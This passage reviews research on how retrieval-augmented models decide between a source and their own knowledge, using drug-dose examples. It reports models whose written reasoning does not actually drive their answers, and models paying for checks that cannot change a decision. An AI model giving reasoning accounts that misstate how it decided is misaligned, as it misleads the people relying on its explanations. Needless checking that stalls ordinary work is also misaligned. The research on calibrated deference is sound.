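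Pham Van and Tran trained the selector on data in which the source was right a quarter of the time, so its probabilities assume a reliability of π₀ = 0.25. In a deployment where the reliability is π, the adjustment is

logit P′ = logit P + logit π − logit π₀

The logit of a probability is the logarithm of its odds, so adding logits multiplies odds. Suppose the selector gives the hospital list's 20 mg a probability P of 0.6, or odds of 1.5 to 1, and the odds for π₀ are 1 to 3. If the list is right 90% of the time, its odds are 9 to 1, which is 27 times those for π₀. Multiplying 1.5 by 27 gives odds of 40.5 to 1, or a probability of 0.98, and the assistant answers 20 mg. If the list is right only 10% of the time, its odds are a third of those for π₀. Dividing 1.5 by 3 gives odds of 0.5 to 1, or a probability of 0.33, and the assistant doesn't give the list's figure.

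The system adjusts only the source's candidates. If the list becomes less reliable, the model's competing answer should become more probable, but the formula leaves its probability unchanged. Suppose the selector had given 20 mg a probability of 0.6, 30 mg 0.35, and some other figure 0.05. Bayes' rule at π = 0.1 would raise the model's 30 mg to 0.58, high enough for the system to give it as the answer. The system would instead keep it at 0.35 and decline to answer. At high values of π, the system may keep the model's answer more often than it should.

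### How much the system gains

With π at 0.25, the system scored 35.0 overall with Llama, compared with 27.5 for the best existing method. With Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, a stronger model, it scored 45.3 against 29.4. Most of the gain came from cases with wrong sources, where Qwen's score rose from −63.9 for the plain reader to 17.9 for the system.

The researchers then mixed right and wrong sources in different proportions and set π to the true share of right ones. For each mixture, they compared the system with the existing method that did best.

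| Share of right sources | Lead with Qwen | Lead with Llama |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 25.7 | 10.7 |
| 25% | 25.8 | 11.7 |
| 50% | 21.3 | 4.4 |
| 75% | 11.4 | 4.1 |
| 99% | 1.5 | 0.7 |

The last two leads for Llama and the last one for Qwen are small enough to be due to chance. So when the drug list is good, the system offers very little beyond following the list.

The notes contributed most. Without them, the score fell by 21.7 points with Qwen and 14.4 with Llama. When Qwen was given a wrong source for questions it could answer unaided, it got 8.2% right with a prompt that merely allowed it to use its own knowledge, and 67.0% with the notes. So Qwen still had the knowledge, but reading a wrong source had kept it out of the answer.

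Doctors might find the two-sided answer more useful than the single one. When the source was wrong, the plain reader using Qwen gave a wrong answer with no warning 69.2% of the time, compared with 11.1% for the new system. The new system also reported a conflict in 12.7% of cases where the source was right. Nobody has tested whether people read these warnings or act on them. The system needs about a dozen calls to the model and takes about five seconds per question, while the plain reader takes less than a tenth of a second.

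### Where it stopped working

Pham Van and Tran developed the system on GRACE, so they treat those scores as an upper bound. For an outside test, they ran the system once on ClashEval, whose web pages mostly contain altered answers, after fixing both the system and their predictions. With Qwen it scored −22.5, far above the plain reader's −53.9 but level with Astute RAG. With Llama it scored −29.1, ahead of the plain reader (−40.2), CK-PLUG (−41.3) and AdaCAD (−50.4). GenRead did best with Llama, at −9.5, by ignoring the documents and declining 62% of the questions. This strategy works on ClashEval because 89% of the documents are wrong, but it would be a poor policy elsewhere.

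The selector had learned from graph facts, but ClashEval uses ordinary prose. Its probabilities with Llama were much too high there, as the earlier discussion of label shift described. Setting π to the true share of unaltered documents reduced the average gap between stated probability and accuracy only from 0.35 to 0.31. On GRACE, the gap was about 0.03 with Qwen and 0.05 with Llama. Changing π only adjusts the selector's original probability, so it can't correct an error in that probability. If the 0.6 in the worked example should have been 0.2, the right result at π = 0.1 would be 0.08, not 0.33.

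Llama also lost points because it often wrote answers such as "Piqray | 300 MG", and the system kept only the part before the bar. When a question asked for a dose, the selector had the drug's name but no dose to choose. With unaltered documents, the system scored 44.8, compared with 75.3 for the plain reader, and raising π didn't close the gap.

The other outside test used 1,000 yes-or-no questions about housing statutes. Without a source, Qwen got 60% of them wrong, so its notes were of little use. The system scored 2.0 at π = 0.25 and 8.8 at π = 0.99, but the plain reader scored 11.4. With Llama, the test showed almost nothing about how to combine sources, because the plain reader never began an answer with "yes" or "no".

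Pham Van and Tran advise against using the system where the model doesn't know the subject, or where the source is curated and trusted, and they don't consider it reliable enough for medical or legal decisions. With an error rate of 5% or less, the version with Qwen could answer 93% of questions when every ClashEval document was unaltered, but only 16% when one document in ten was altered.

### Where π would come from

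In the main tests, the researchers knew the true share of correct sources, which a hospital doesn't know. Pham Van and Tran suggest setting π to 0.25 for unverified sources, 0.5 for mostly reliable ones and at least 0.9 for curated ones. They leave estimating π from unlabelled questions to future work. Rough values may be enough in some cases, since the system's overall score on GRACE hardly changed between π = 0.1 and π = 0.5.

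The most direct way to measure the source's accuracy is to have a pharmacist check its answers to a random sample of real questions from doctors. The sample should include questions on which the source and the model agree. In the earlier example, the list was right about 98% of drugs but only 90.7% of the conflicts. Entering 90.7% would count the disagreement twice, because the selector already uses it as evidence when calculating P.

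The sample should measure the accuracy of the answers that reach the model, not of the entries in the database. A list that is 98% accurate could supply far fewer right answers if the search often returns the entry for a different drug. Small samples also give imprecise estimates. If 95 of 100 answers are right, the true share could easily be anywhere from 89% to 98%. Those are odds of about 8 to 1 and 49 to 1, so the adjusted odds for the list's answer could be off by a factor of six.

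Estimating π without a pharmacist, from how often the list and the model agree, is unreliable. If their errors are independent and they never make the same mistake, the share of agreements is π × *m*, where *m* is the model's accuracy. With 784 agreements in 1,000 and a model that is right 80% of the time, π is 0.784 ÷ 0.8, or 98%, which is correct. If the model has learned some of the list's errors, as in the earlier variant of the example, they agree on 811 drugs, and the same calculation gives an impossible 101%. The estimate also needs *m*, which somebody would have to measure by checking answers.

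### Separating the two beliefs in a prompt

*Does RAG Know When Retrieval Is Wrong?* (Chen, Qian and colleagues, 2026) describes a simpler method that needs no trained selector or access to the model's logits. It uses a single prompt with five steps. The model gives the answer the source implies, gives its own answer, compares the two, identifies the claim behind any conflict and checks it against established facts, and then decides.

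The test used 2,250 questions, each with its original passage and an altered one. With altered passages, Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 63.0% of questions correctly with an ordinary prompt and 78.1% with the five steps. Accuracy was 73.5% with a prompt that only told the model to override the passage when it conflicted with established facts, so a good part of the gain came from simply asking for the check. In a harder test, where the passage stated a popular misconception, the five steps raised accuracy from 15.0% to 62.0%.

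However, the five steps lowered accuracy with the original passages by 17.7 points, from 84.9% to 67.2%. Since they raised it by 15.1 points with altered passages, the method improves overall accuracy only if more than about 54% of passages are altered, and a curated source that bad would not be worth using. Chen and colleagues present the method as a way of studying conflicts, not as a prompt for general use. They also tried applying it only when another prompt detected a strong contradiction. This version reached 68.5% accuracy on altered passages, one point higher than applying the method to the same number of questions chosen at random.

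In the second step, the model gives its "own" answer with the passage already in its context. Models have trouble setting aside a plausible passage, so this answer may differ from the one the model would have given without it. Pham Van and Tran's notes have the same weakness, because the model writes them after seeing the source's facts.

The written steps also do not always explain the final answer. Chen and colleagues inserted a sentence into the model's reasoning stating that it would trust the passage completely and that there was no conflict. Gemini's accuracy fell from 78.1% to 28.0%, though this may be partly because Gemini treated the sentence as an instruction. The accuracy of three Claude models barely changed, even though the five steps had improved it by 2.2 to 4.6 points. A doctor reading such a model's account of how it weighed 20 mg against 30 mg would have little reason to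 think the account had determined the dose.

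## Training a model to defer only when it should

Developers can also change how a model treats its sources by fine-tuning it (training it further on a smaller set of examples). If each example pairs a question with a source, the model learns whichever way of treating the source scores best on those examples, so the choice of examples matters at least as much as the training method.

### What each mixture of examples rewards

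Suppose a developer writes training questions from the hospital's drug list and uses only correct entries. Copying the list then always earns full marks, and the model learns nothing about spotting a bad entry. If the developer makes every entry wrong, ignoring the list earns full marks. To learn when to defer, a model needs questions where both it and the source are right, where both are wrong, where only the source is right, and where only the model is right.

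| Training examples | What scores best | Likely fault in use |
|---|---|---|
| Source always right | Copy the source | Repeats the source's mistakes |
| Source always wrong | Ignore the source | Keeps outdated answers |
| Source and own answer always agree | Either one | No practice with conflicts |
| All four combinations, one level of reliability | Weigh the clues, starting from that level's odds | Wrong starting odds wherever reliability differs |
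| All four combinations, several stated levels | Weigh the clues and the stated reliability | Needs a good estimate of π |

Many researchers train on equal numbers of right and wrong sources, which teaches a model to trust a curated source too little. If the source is right 50% of the time and the model 80%, the odds that the source is right in a conflict are 0.5 × 0.2 to 0.5 × 0.8, or 1 to 4. With no other evidence, the model does best on that mixture by always keeping its own answer. At the hospital, where the list is right about 98% of drugs, that policy would be right in only 16 of the 216 conflicts. Even a model that had learned perfectly which clues suggest a mistake could go wrong there, because it would start from odds in the list's favor that were 49 times too low.

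One remedy is to train the model on sources of varying reliability and state each source's reliability in the prompt, for example that about 98% of a list's entries are correct.

In training examples where both the source and the model's own answer are wrong, a wrong answer must score less than a refusal, as it does in Pham Van and Tran's scoring. Otherwise the model learns to guess.

### How ordinary training shifts the balance

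Developers turn a program that continues text into an assistant partly through instruction tuning, which trains it on requests paired with good replies. Goyal, Baek and colleagues (2024) found in *Context-Parametric Inversion* that models' reliance on the input rose at first and then fell as the tuning went on, although one might expect tuning to make them steadily better at using documents. The fall began quite early, while scores on standard tests were still improving. It appeared with three common tuning datasets and in the Llama, Mistral and Pythia model families.

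Goyal and colleagues trace the fall to examples in which the input agrees with what the model has already learned. A passage that names Paris as the capital of France teaches the model little about using the input if it would have answered Paris anyway. Training on such examples can strengthen the model's memory instead. They tried to correct this by changing the data, but the gains were limited.

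Later work partly supports the finding. *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that added sentences lowered performance on factual questions by 25.5%, 31.9% and 13.5% in three base models, and by 15.3%, 9.5% and 4.5% after instruction tuning. So tuning weakened the influence of the input without removing it. The paper compares the models only before and after tuning, so it can't confirm the early rise.

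*On the Loss of Context-awareness in General Instruction Fine-tuning* (2024) studied the simpler skill of finding information in a text. Tuned models lost some of this skill when their input used the chat format. Few examples in three tuning datasets depended on supplied text. Marking those examples improved performance on tasks that depend on supplied text.

Training can also make a model rely too much on its input. *Context Scaling is No Free Lunch* (2026) reports experiments on models trained from scratch on artificial tasks, with worked examples in the input. On tasks that manipulated bits and strings, models given more examples in training came to depend on them, and misleading examples then reduced their accuracy almost to chance. On a simple arithmetic task, longer inputs made no difference. According to the paper, models come to depend on the input when using it is easier than learning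 the rule. If so, Goyal's result is the reverse case, in which relying on memory was easier. A developer therefore needs some training examples on which relying on the input gives the wrong answer, and others on which relying on memory does.

Adding only one kind of passage to the training data can overcorrect. *Beyond Black-Box Interventions* (2025) describes training a model on passages that contradict what it has learned, so that it relies on retrieved text. This may suit a system that has to report what its documents say, but if the added passages are false, it also rewards the model for deferring when it shouldn't.

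### Training on arguments for both sides

In *To Trust or Not to Trust?* (2024), Huang, Chen and colleagues tried to make a model answer correctly whether its source is right or wrong, a goal they call situated faithfulness. They paired each question with one correct and one incorrect passage, and averaged the model's accuracy on the two. Some of the incorrect passages came from real mistakes in Reddit posts.

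The simplest of their successful methods needs no training. The model keeps its own answer if its confidence exceeds a threshold, such as 50%, and otherwise gives the source's answer. In another, the model writes out its reasons for trusting itself and for trusting the source before it chooses.

They then used direct preference optimisation (DPO) to train Llama-3-8B to reason better. DPO takes two replies to the same input and adjusts the weights to make the better one more likely relative to the other. If the model's own answer was wrong, the researchers gave it a correct passage, asked it to explain why the passage was right, and used that explanation as the preferred reply. They then told the model, falsely, that its own answer was right, and used its defence of that answer as the rejected reply. They did the reverse for questions the model had answered correctly.

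Averaging the paper's results over its six question sets gives these figures for Llama-3-8B:

| Method | Accuracy with correct source | Accuracy with incorrect source | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt with the source | 91.8% | 10.2% | 51.0% |
| Own answer if confident, otherwise the source | 74.1% | 43.3% | 58.7% |
| Written reasoning, no training | 79.5% | 27.5% | 53.5% |
| Written reasoning, after training | 82.5% | 42.3% | 62.4% |

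Without a source, the model was right 47.4% of the time, so the trained model's 42.3% with incorrect passages is close to the most one could expect. But with correct passages, the trained model scored about 9 points lower than the plain prompt. If the source were right 98% of the time, the trained model's overall accuracy would be about 82%, compared with 90% for the plain prompt.

The training used four of the six sets. On the other two, the paper reports an average gain of 5.9 points over the same reasoning without training. The gain over the plain prompt was only 2.7 points on FreshQA, which includes time-sensitive questions, and 0.4 on ClashEval, the set with altered drug pages.

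Variety in the training data helped. When Huang and colleagues used one question set instead of four, the score of a simplified version of the method fell from 53.4% to 43.7% on FreshQA. Llama-3-8B also learned less from GPT-4o's reasoning than from its own. GPT-4o has learned facts that Llama-3-8B hasn't, so training on its explanations may have taught Llama to cite facts it lacks.

Without further training, GPT-4o gained up to 24.2 points over the plain prompt when instructed to weigh both sides. A hospital using a strong model should probably try this kind of prompt before training the model.

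### Rewarding relevance instead of truth

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2024) also used preference training in *KnowPO*, but they defined the right answer differently. They wanted a model to use any passage that answers the question, whether or not the passage is true, and to use its own knowledge only if no passage answers it.

Each training input contained four documents. In half of the design, one document gave an answer that contradicted the model's, and the other three were distractions. In the other half, none of the four answered the question. In one of the paper's examples, the question is who the Democratic candidate was in the 2024 US presidential election. The model's own answer is Joe Biden, but a document reports that he has withdrawn and that Kamala Harris is the presumed nominee. The preferred reply is Harris. The rejected replies are Biden, which ignores the document, and Mark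 Kelly, whom the document mentions only as a possible running mate.

With the training, Baichuan2-7B followed a relevant passage 80.6% of the time on the main test, up from 43.5%. When every passage was irrelevant, it kept its own answer 38.8% of the time, up from 9.8%. On medical questions, which the training had not covered, the first rate rose from 58.7% to 96.2% and the second from 10.7% to 24.1%.

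These gains would help if a search returned the entry for the wrong drug, but they don't show that the model became better at recognising false entries. On another test, where all the contradicting passages were false, the model followed them 65.0% of the time before training and 93.5% after. The paper counts this as an improvement because the training was meant to make the model adhere to the source. But if a doctor asked how much of a drug a patient can safely take, this increased over-deference would make the model more likely to repeat a false dose from the source.

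KnowPO also shows how accidental features of the data can change how often a model defers. In the first version of the dataset, preferred replies were often longer than rejected ones. A model trained on this version followed relevant passages only 54.5% of the time, compared with 80.6% after Zhang and colleagues matched the lengths. The model seems to have learned to favour long answers, and its longer answers tended to come from memory.

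### Protecting a correct memory

In reinforcement learning, a model writes several answers, a program scores them, and training makes the better ones more likely. This works poorly when a wrong source is so persuasive that the model never writes the right answer. *Resisting Contextual Interference in RAG via Parametric-Knowledge Reinforcement* (2025) introduces Knowledgeable-R1, a method for this problem.

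Suppose the true limit is 30 mg and the list has 20 mg by mistake. The model writes four answers with the list in its input, and all four give 20 mg. Each scores zero, so ordinary reinforcement learning has no better answer to reinforce.

Knowledgeable-R1 has the model answer without the list as well. Suppose three of those four answers give 30 mg and one gives 25 mg. The method pools all eight scores and calculates

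advantage = (score − average score) ÷ standard deviation

The average reward is 0.375 and the standard deviation is about 0.48, so the three right answers get an advantage of about 1.29 and the five wrong ones about −0.77. Training then makes "30 mg" more likely when the list is in the input, even though the model wrote that answer without the list.

The method also multiplies the penalty for wrong answers from memory by a number β between 0.01 and 1. Without this reduction, the model would soon learn from the correct sources in the training set to stop using its memory. In the main experiment, β fell to 0.01 within eight steps. In the example, the penalty for a wrong answer from memory was then about 0.008, while the penalty for a wrong answer copied from the list was still 0.77.

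The researchers trained on equal numbers of correct and incorrect passages. Unusually, they also report results for all four cells, comparing their method with ordinary reinforcement learning on Qwen2.5-7B.

| Own answer | Source | Several conflicts: ordinary | Several conflicts: Knowledgeable-R1 | One-step questions: ordinary | One-step questions: Knowledgeable-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 93.2% | 95.2% | 97.3% | 97.8% |
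| Right | Wrong | 46.5% | 79.6% | 62.5% | 66.0% |
| Wrong | Right | 72.2% | 69.1% | 72.0% | 73.1% |
| Wrong | Wrong | 10.4% | 22.6% | 8.6% | 11.9% |

The method protected correct memories far better when the passages contained several conflicting facts. It gained only 3.5 points on one-step questions, which are closer to looking up a dose. Llama-3.1-8B gained 11 points on the same kind of question, so the benefit also depends on the model.

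The last row covers cases where neither the source nor the model's earlier answer was right, and the trained model was still wrong in most of them. The method rewards correct answers but not declining to answer, so it does little to train the model to respond "I don't know" to the doctor.

In another experiment, only 1% of the training passages were wrong, and Knowledgeable-R1 still did better than ordinary reinforcement learning when tested on wrong passages. The paper takes this as proof that the model learned how to decide between a passage and its memory, rather than just learning the proportions in its training data. But the reduced penalty favours memory whatever the proportions, which could produce the same result. Distinguishing these explanations would also require knowing how often the model rejected correct passages after each kind of training.

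### Giving the model three warning signals

Ye, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing through the Conflict*, leave most of the model alone and train small additions to it. Their system, TCR, calculates three numbers for each question and passage:

- how closely the passage matches the question's topic;
- how consistent the two are factually;
- how likely the model is to be able to answer without help.

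TCR separates topic from fact with two small networks, trained on statements from Wikidata and on paraphrases, contradictions and unrelated sentences that GPT-4o wrote for them. One network learned to place paraphrases and contradictions close together because they share a topic, while the other learned to keep them apart because they disagree. TCR then turns the three numbers into a signal and puts it at the start of the model's input, along with 20 trainable "soft tokens", which work like words in a prompt but don't correspond to real words.

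With TCR, models recovered from gaps in their own knowledge 21.4 percentage points more often than with a plain prompt, and misleading passages overrode them 29.3 points less often. Few methods reduce both errors. When the researchers added distracting text to 30% of the input, accuracy fell by 7.2 points with TCR and 18.4 with the plain prompt. TCR also did better on two subjects it hadn't trained on, scoring 55.8 against 46.7 on biomedical questions and 52.7 against 44.1 on financial ones.

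The factual signal, like the size of a disagreement, can't show which side is right. The third number provides the clue about that, and it resembles Huang's confidence threshold. TCR should therefore have trouble when a model has high confidence in outdated knowledge.

False alarms are another risk with a curated source. Ye and colleagues derive a formula for the errors that a conflict detector adds, and conclude that missing a bad passage is usually the greater danger. False alarms matter more when bad passages are rare. In an invented example, 2% of passages are bad, and the detector catches 80% of them but also flags 10% of the good ones. The model errs on 5% of unflagged good passages, 20% of all flagged passages and 90% of the bad passages the detector misses. Compared with a constant 5% error rate, false alarms add about 1.5 percentage points of error, and bad passages, whether caught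 or missed, add about 0.6. For a good drug list, most of the added errors would come from false alarms.

### Users, documents and 27 models

Real conversations often contain a user's opinion as well as a document. *How Large Language Models Balance Internal Knowledge with User and Document Assertions* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 27 models on multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge and arithmetic. A user, a document or both stated an answer, which could be right or wrong.

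In 39 of 54 combinations of model and question set, the document influenced the model more than the user did. Training after the initial phase strengthened this preference for documents in both model families where the researchers could compare the stages; the Llama models had favoured users before that training. But when the assertions included details specific to the question, models gave users and documents almost equal weight. A fluent, specific claim from a patient could therefore influence a model almost as much as the same claim in a drug reference.

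Most models failed to distinguish helpful assertions from harmful ones. On average, they accepted a correct assertion 78 to 90% of the time when their own answer was wrong, depending on the question set and who made the assertion. They kept a correct answer against a wrong assertion only 31 to 41% of the time.

Li and colleagues then fine-tuned two models in two ways. Standard training used questions alone, and mixed training used all 13 combinations of user and document assertions, including none. The results for Qwen3-8B were:

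| Measure | Before | Standard training | Mixed training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy with no assertion | 66.1% | 76.1% | 74.6% |
| Accuracy with correct assertions | 96.7% | 96.7% | 89.6% |
| Accuracy with wrong assertions | 10.7% | 21.4% | 51.7% |
| Kept its own answer when only that was right | 18% | 31% | 67% |
| Accepted the assertion when only that was right | 92% | 88% | 65% |

Mixed training made the model much harder to mislead and hardly affected its scores on two general tests. But the model also became much worse at accepting corrections, with its failure rate rising from 8% to 35%, although the paper describes its willingness to accept them as still high. Standard training would give better overall accuracy with a source that is right more than about 81% of the time.

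### Learning from a track record

All these methods judge a source mainly from the current question. A doctor who has used two drug references for years also knows which one tends to be right. *Epistemic Context Learning* (Zhou, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can use a source's track record in this way.

In one experiment, a model saw five earlier questions with answers from two other models, its "peers", and then a new question with the peers' answers to it. One peer was always right and the other always wrong. After reinforcement learning that rewarded only correct final answers, Qwen2.5-3B solved 86.5% of a set of maths problems when the peers also showed their reasoning.

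However, the model had learned very little from the record. When the researchers swapped the peers' roles on the new question, so that the previously reliable one was wrong, accuracy fell only to 81.1%. A model that trusted the record would have done much worse. The model was mostly picking the more convincing of the two answers instead of checking the reasoning itself, which would have been a good reason to ignore the record. When both peers were wrong, its accuracy fell to 48.7%, and to 5.4% in the version where peers gave answers without reasoning.

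The remedy has two stages. First, the model sees only the record and writes a short assessment of each peer. It then sees these assessments, the new question and the peers' answers, but not the record. Separating the stages prevents the model from judging a peer's reliability by how convincing the latest answer sounds. Even without training, this change raised Qwen2.5-3B's score on a set of coding problems from 50.0% to 75.7% when peers gave only their answers.

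Zhou and colleagues also added a reward for naming the reliable peer at the end of the first stage. With their full method, a model with 4 billion weights did better than one with 30 billion that had no access to the record.

The test is much easier than judging real sources, because a peer that is always right is easy to tell from one that is always wrong. Telling a list that is 98% accurate from one that is 95% accurate would take hundreds of checked answers. The record also contains the peers' past answers without an answer key, so the model has to grade them itself. This brings back the problem Elga raised, unless a hospital adds its pharmacists' verdicts to the record.

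### From a record to a decision

A model that knows how reliable its partner is must still decide how to act on that knowledge. In *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?*, Chu and Huang (2026) wrote 324 scenarios in which a model works with an imperfect partner and makes three decisions in a row, such as whether to rely on the partner's work, check it or help. The prompt states how the partner behaves and what each option costs, so the researchers could calculate the best choice exactly.

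GPT-5.6 Sol made all three decisions correctly in 96.9% of scenarios, and Qwen3.8 27B in 56.5%. Average accuracy on single decisions ranged from 80.9% to 99.0% across the seven models.

Most models responded to evidence in the right direction but often went too far. In one scenario, the best choice was to keep a basic contract after a partner succeeded and switch to a performance contract after the partner failed. Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash bought the performance contract after success and a more expensive guaranteed one after failure.

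Models also paid for checks they didn't need. A check is worth buying only if its result could change the decision and the expected saving exceeds the fee. In one case, a test cost 0.30 and reduced expected losses by 0.046, but every model except Sol bought it. Sonnet checked in 29 of 32 scenarios where checking was a mistake. Across all models, 61 of the 108 unnecessary checks would have had no value even if they had been free. An assistant that behaves this way might ask a pharmacist to confirm every dose, including doses that would stay the same whatever the pharmacist replied.

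In some scenarios, Chu and Huang gave models the exact probabilities that followed from the evidence. This corrected some decisions but caused new mistakes in others, so a well-calibrated estimate of a source's reliability may not be enough for a model to defer only when it should. The test measures only the last step of deference, because it provided all the rules and the models didn't have to weigh a partner against their own memory.

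### Testing for calibrated deference

A test should report over-deference and under-deference together, because a method can improve one at the expense of the other. The trade-off is easiest to judge by asking how bad a source has to be before the training pays off. If training costs *l* points of accuracy with correct sources and gains *g* points with wrong ones, it helps only if the share of wrong sources exceeds

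*l* ÷ (*l* + *g*)

Applying this to the published results gives:

| Trained model | Compared with | Points lost, correct sources | Points gained, wrong sources | Helps if more than this share of sources is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, confidence reasoning | Plain prompt | 9.3 | 32.1 | 23% |
| Qwen3-8B, mixed assertions | No extra training | 7.2 | 40.9 | 15% |
| Llama-3-8B, mixed assertions | No extra training | 7.8 | 28.2 | 22% |
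| Qwen2.5-7B, Knowledgeable-R1 | Ordinary reinforcement learning | 1.2 | 12.7 | 8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Knowledgeable-R1 | Ordinary reinforcement learning | 2.1 | 8.2 | 21% |

None of these models would be worth using with a list that is wrong about 2% of drugs, partly because researchers trained them on far more wrong sources than a curated collection would contain. Knowledgeable-R1 comes closest, and its researchers found that giving more weight to source-based answers in training closes the gap on correct sources while keeping most of the gain on wrong ones.

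A test should also vary the source's reliability without changing its individual entries. The hospital's list, which is 98% accurate, was right in about 91% of its conflicts with a model that is 80% accurate. A source that is 80% accurate would be right in only 44% of its conflicts with that model, and one that is 50% accurate would be right in 17%. When the prompt gives the source's track record, a calibrated model's confidence in the source should change to match. A model that responds identically at all three levels of accuracy is following a fixed rule.

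Finally, the test should use subjects that don't appear in training, and preferably errors produced in different ways from those in training. If GPT-4o wrote all the false passages, a model might learn to recognise GPT-4o's style and fail on a pharmacist's typing error. Splitting one dataset at random into training and test questions would hide this failure.

| Method | Scores both errors | Varies source reliability | Tested outside its training data | Size of trained models |
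|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence reasoning | Yes | No | Two question sets, with little gain over a plain prompt | 8 billion weights |
| KnowPO | No, it scores relevance | No | Medicine | 7 and 13 billion |
| Knowledgeable-R1 | Yes | In training only | Two sets of multi-step questions | 3 to 14 billion |
| TCR | Yes | Adds distractions | Biomedicine and finance | 8 and 13 billion |
| Mixed assertions | Yes | No | General tests without sources | 8 billion |

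No method in the table has passed all three tests. TCR has the best evidence of working on new subjects, but its results with distracting text don't show how it would handle a source that is wrong more often. Pham Van and Tran's selector, which takes π as an input, did well across many levels of reliability but lost its calibration on outside documents.

The evidence also comes mostly from small models and artificial conflicts. Epistemic Context Learning improved leading models too, but with peers that were always right or always wrong. Only Chu and Huang's test covers a range of recent commercial models with imperfect partners, and it measures how the models behave without training them.

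Revisions to real guidelines could provide better training data. The old and new editions give opposite answers to the same question, in the same style and from the same publisher, so a model couldn't identify the wrong answer by signs that the text was made up. Questions whose answers didn't change would supply the many cases in which an old source is still right. A developer could mix the editions in different proportions to vary π, and hold back one specialty, such as cardiology, for the final test.
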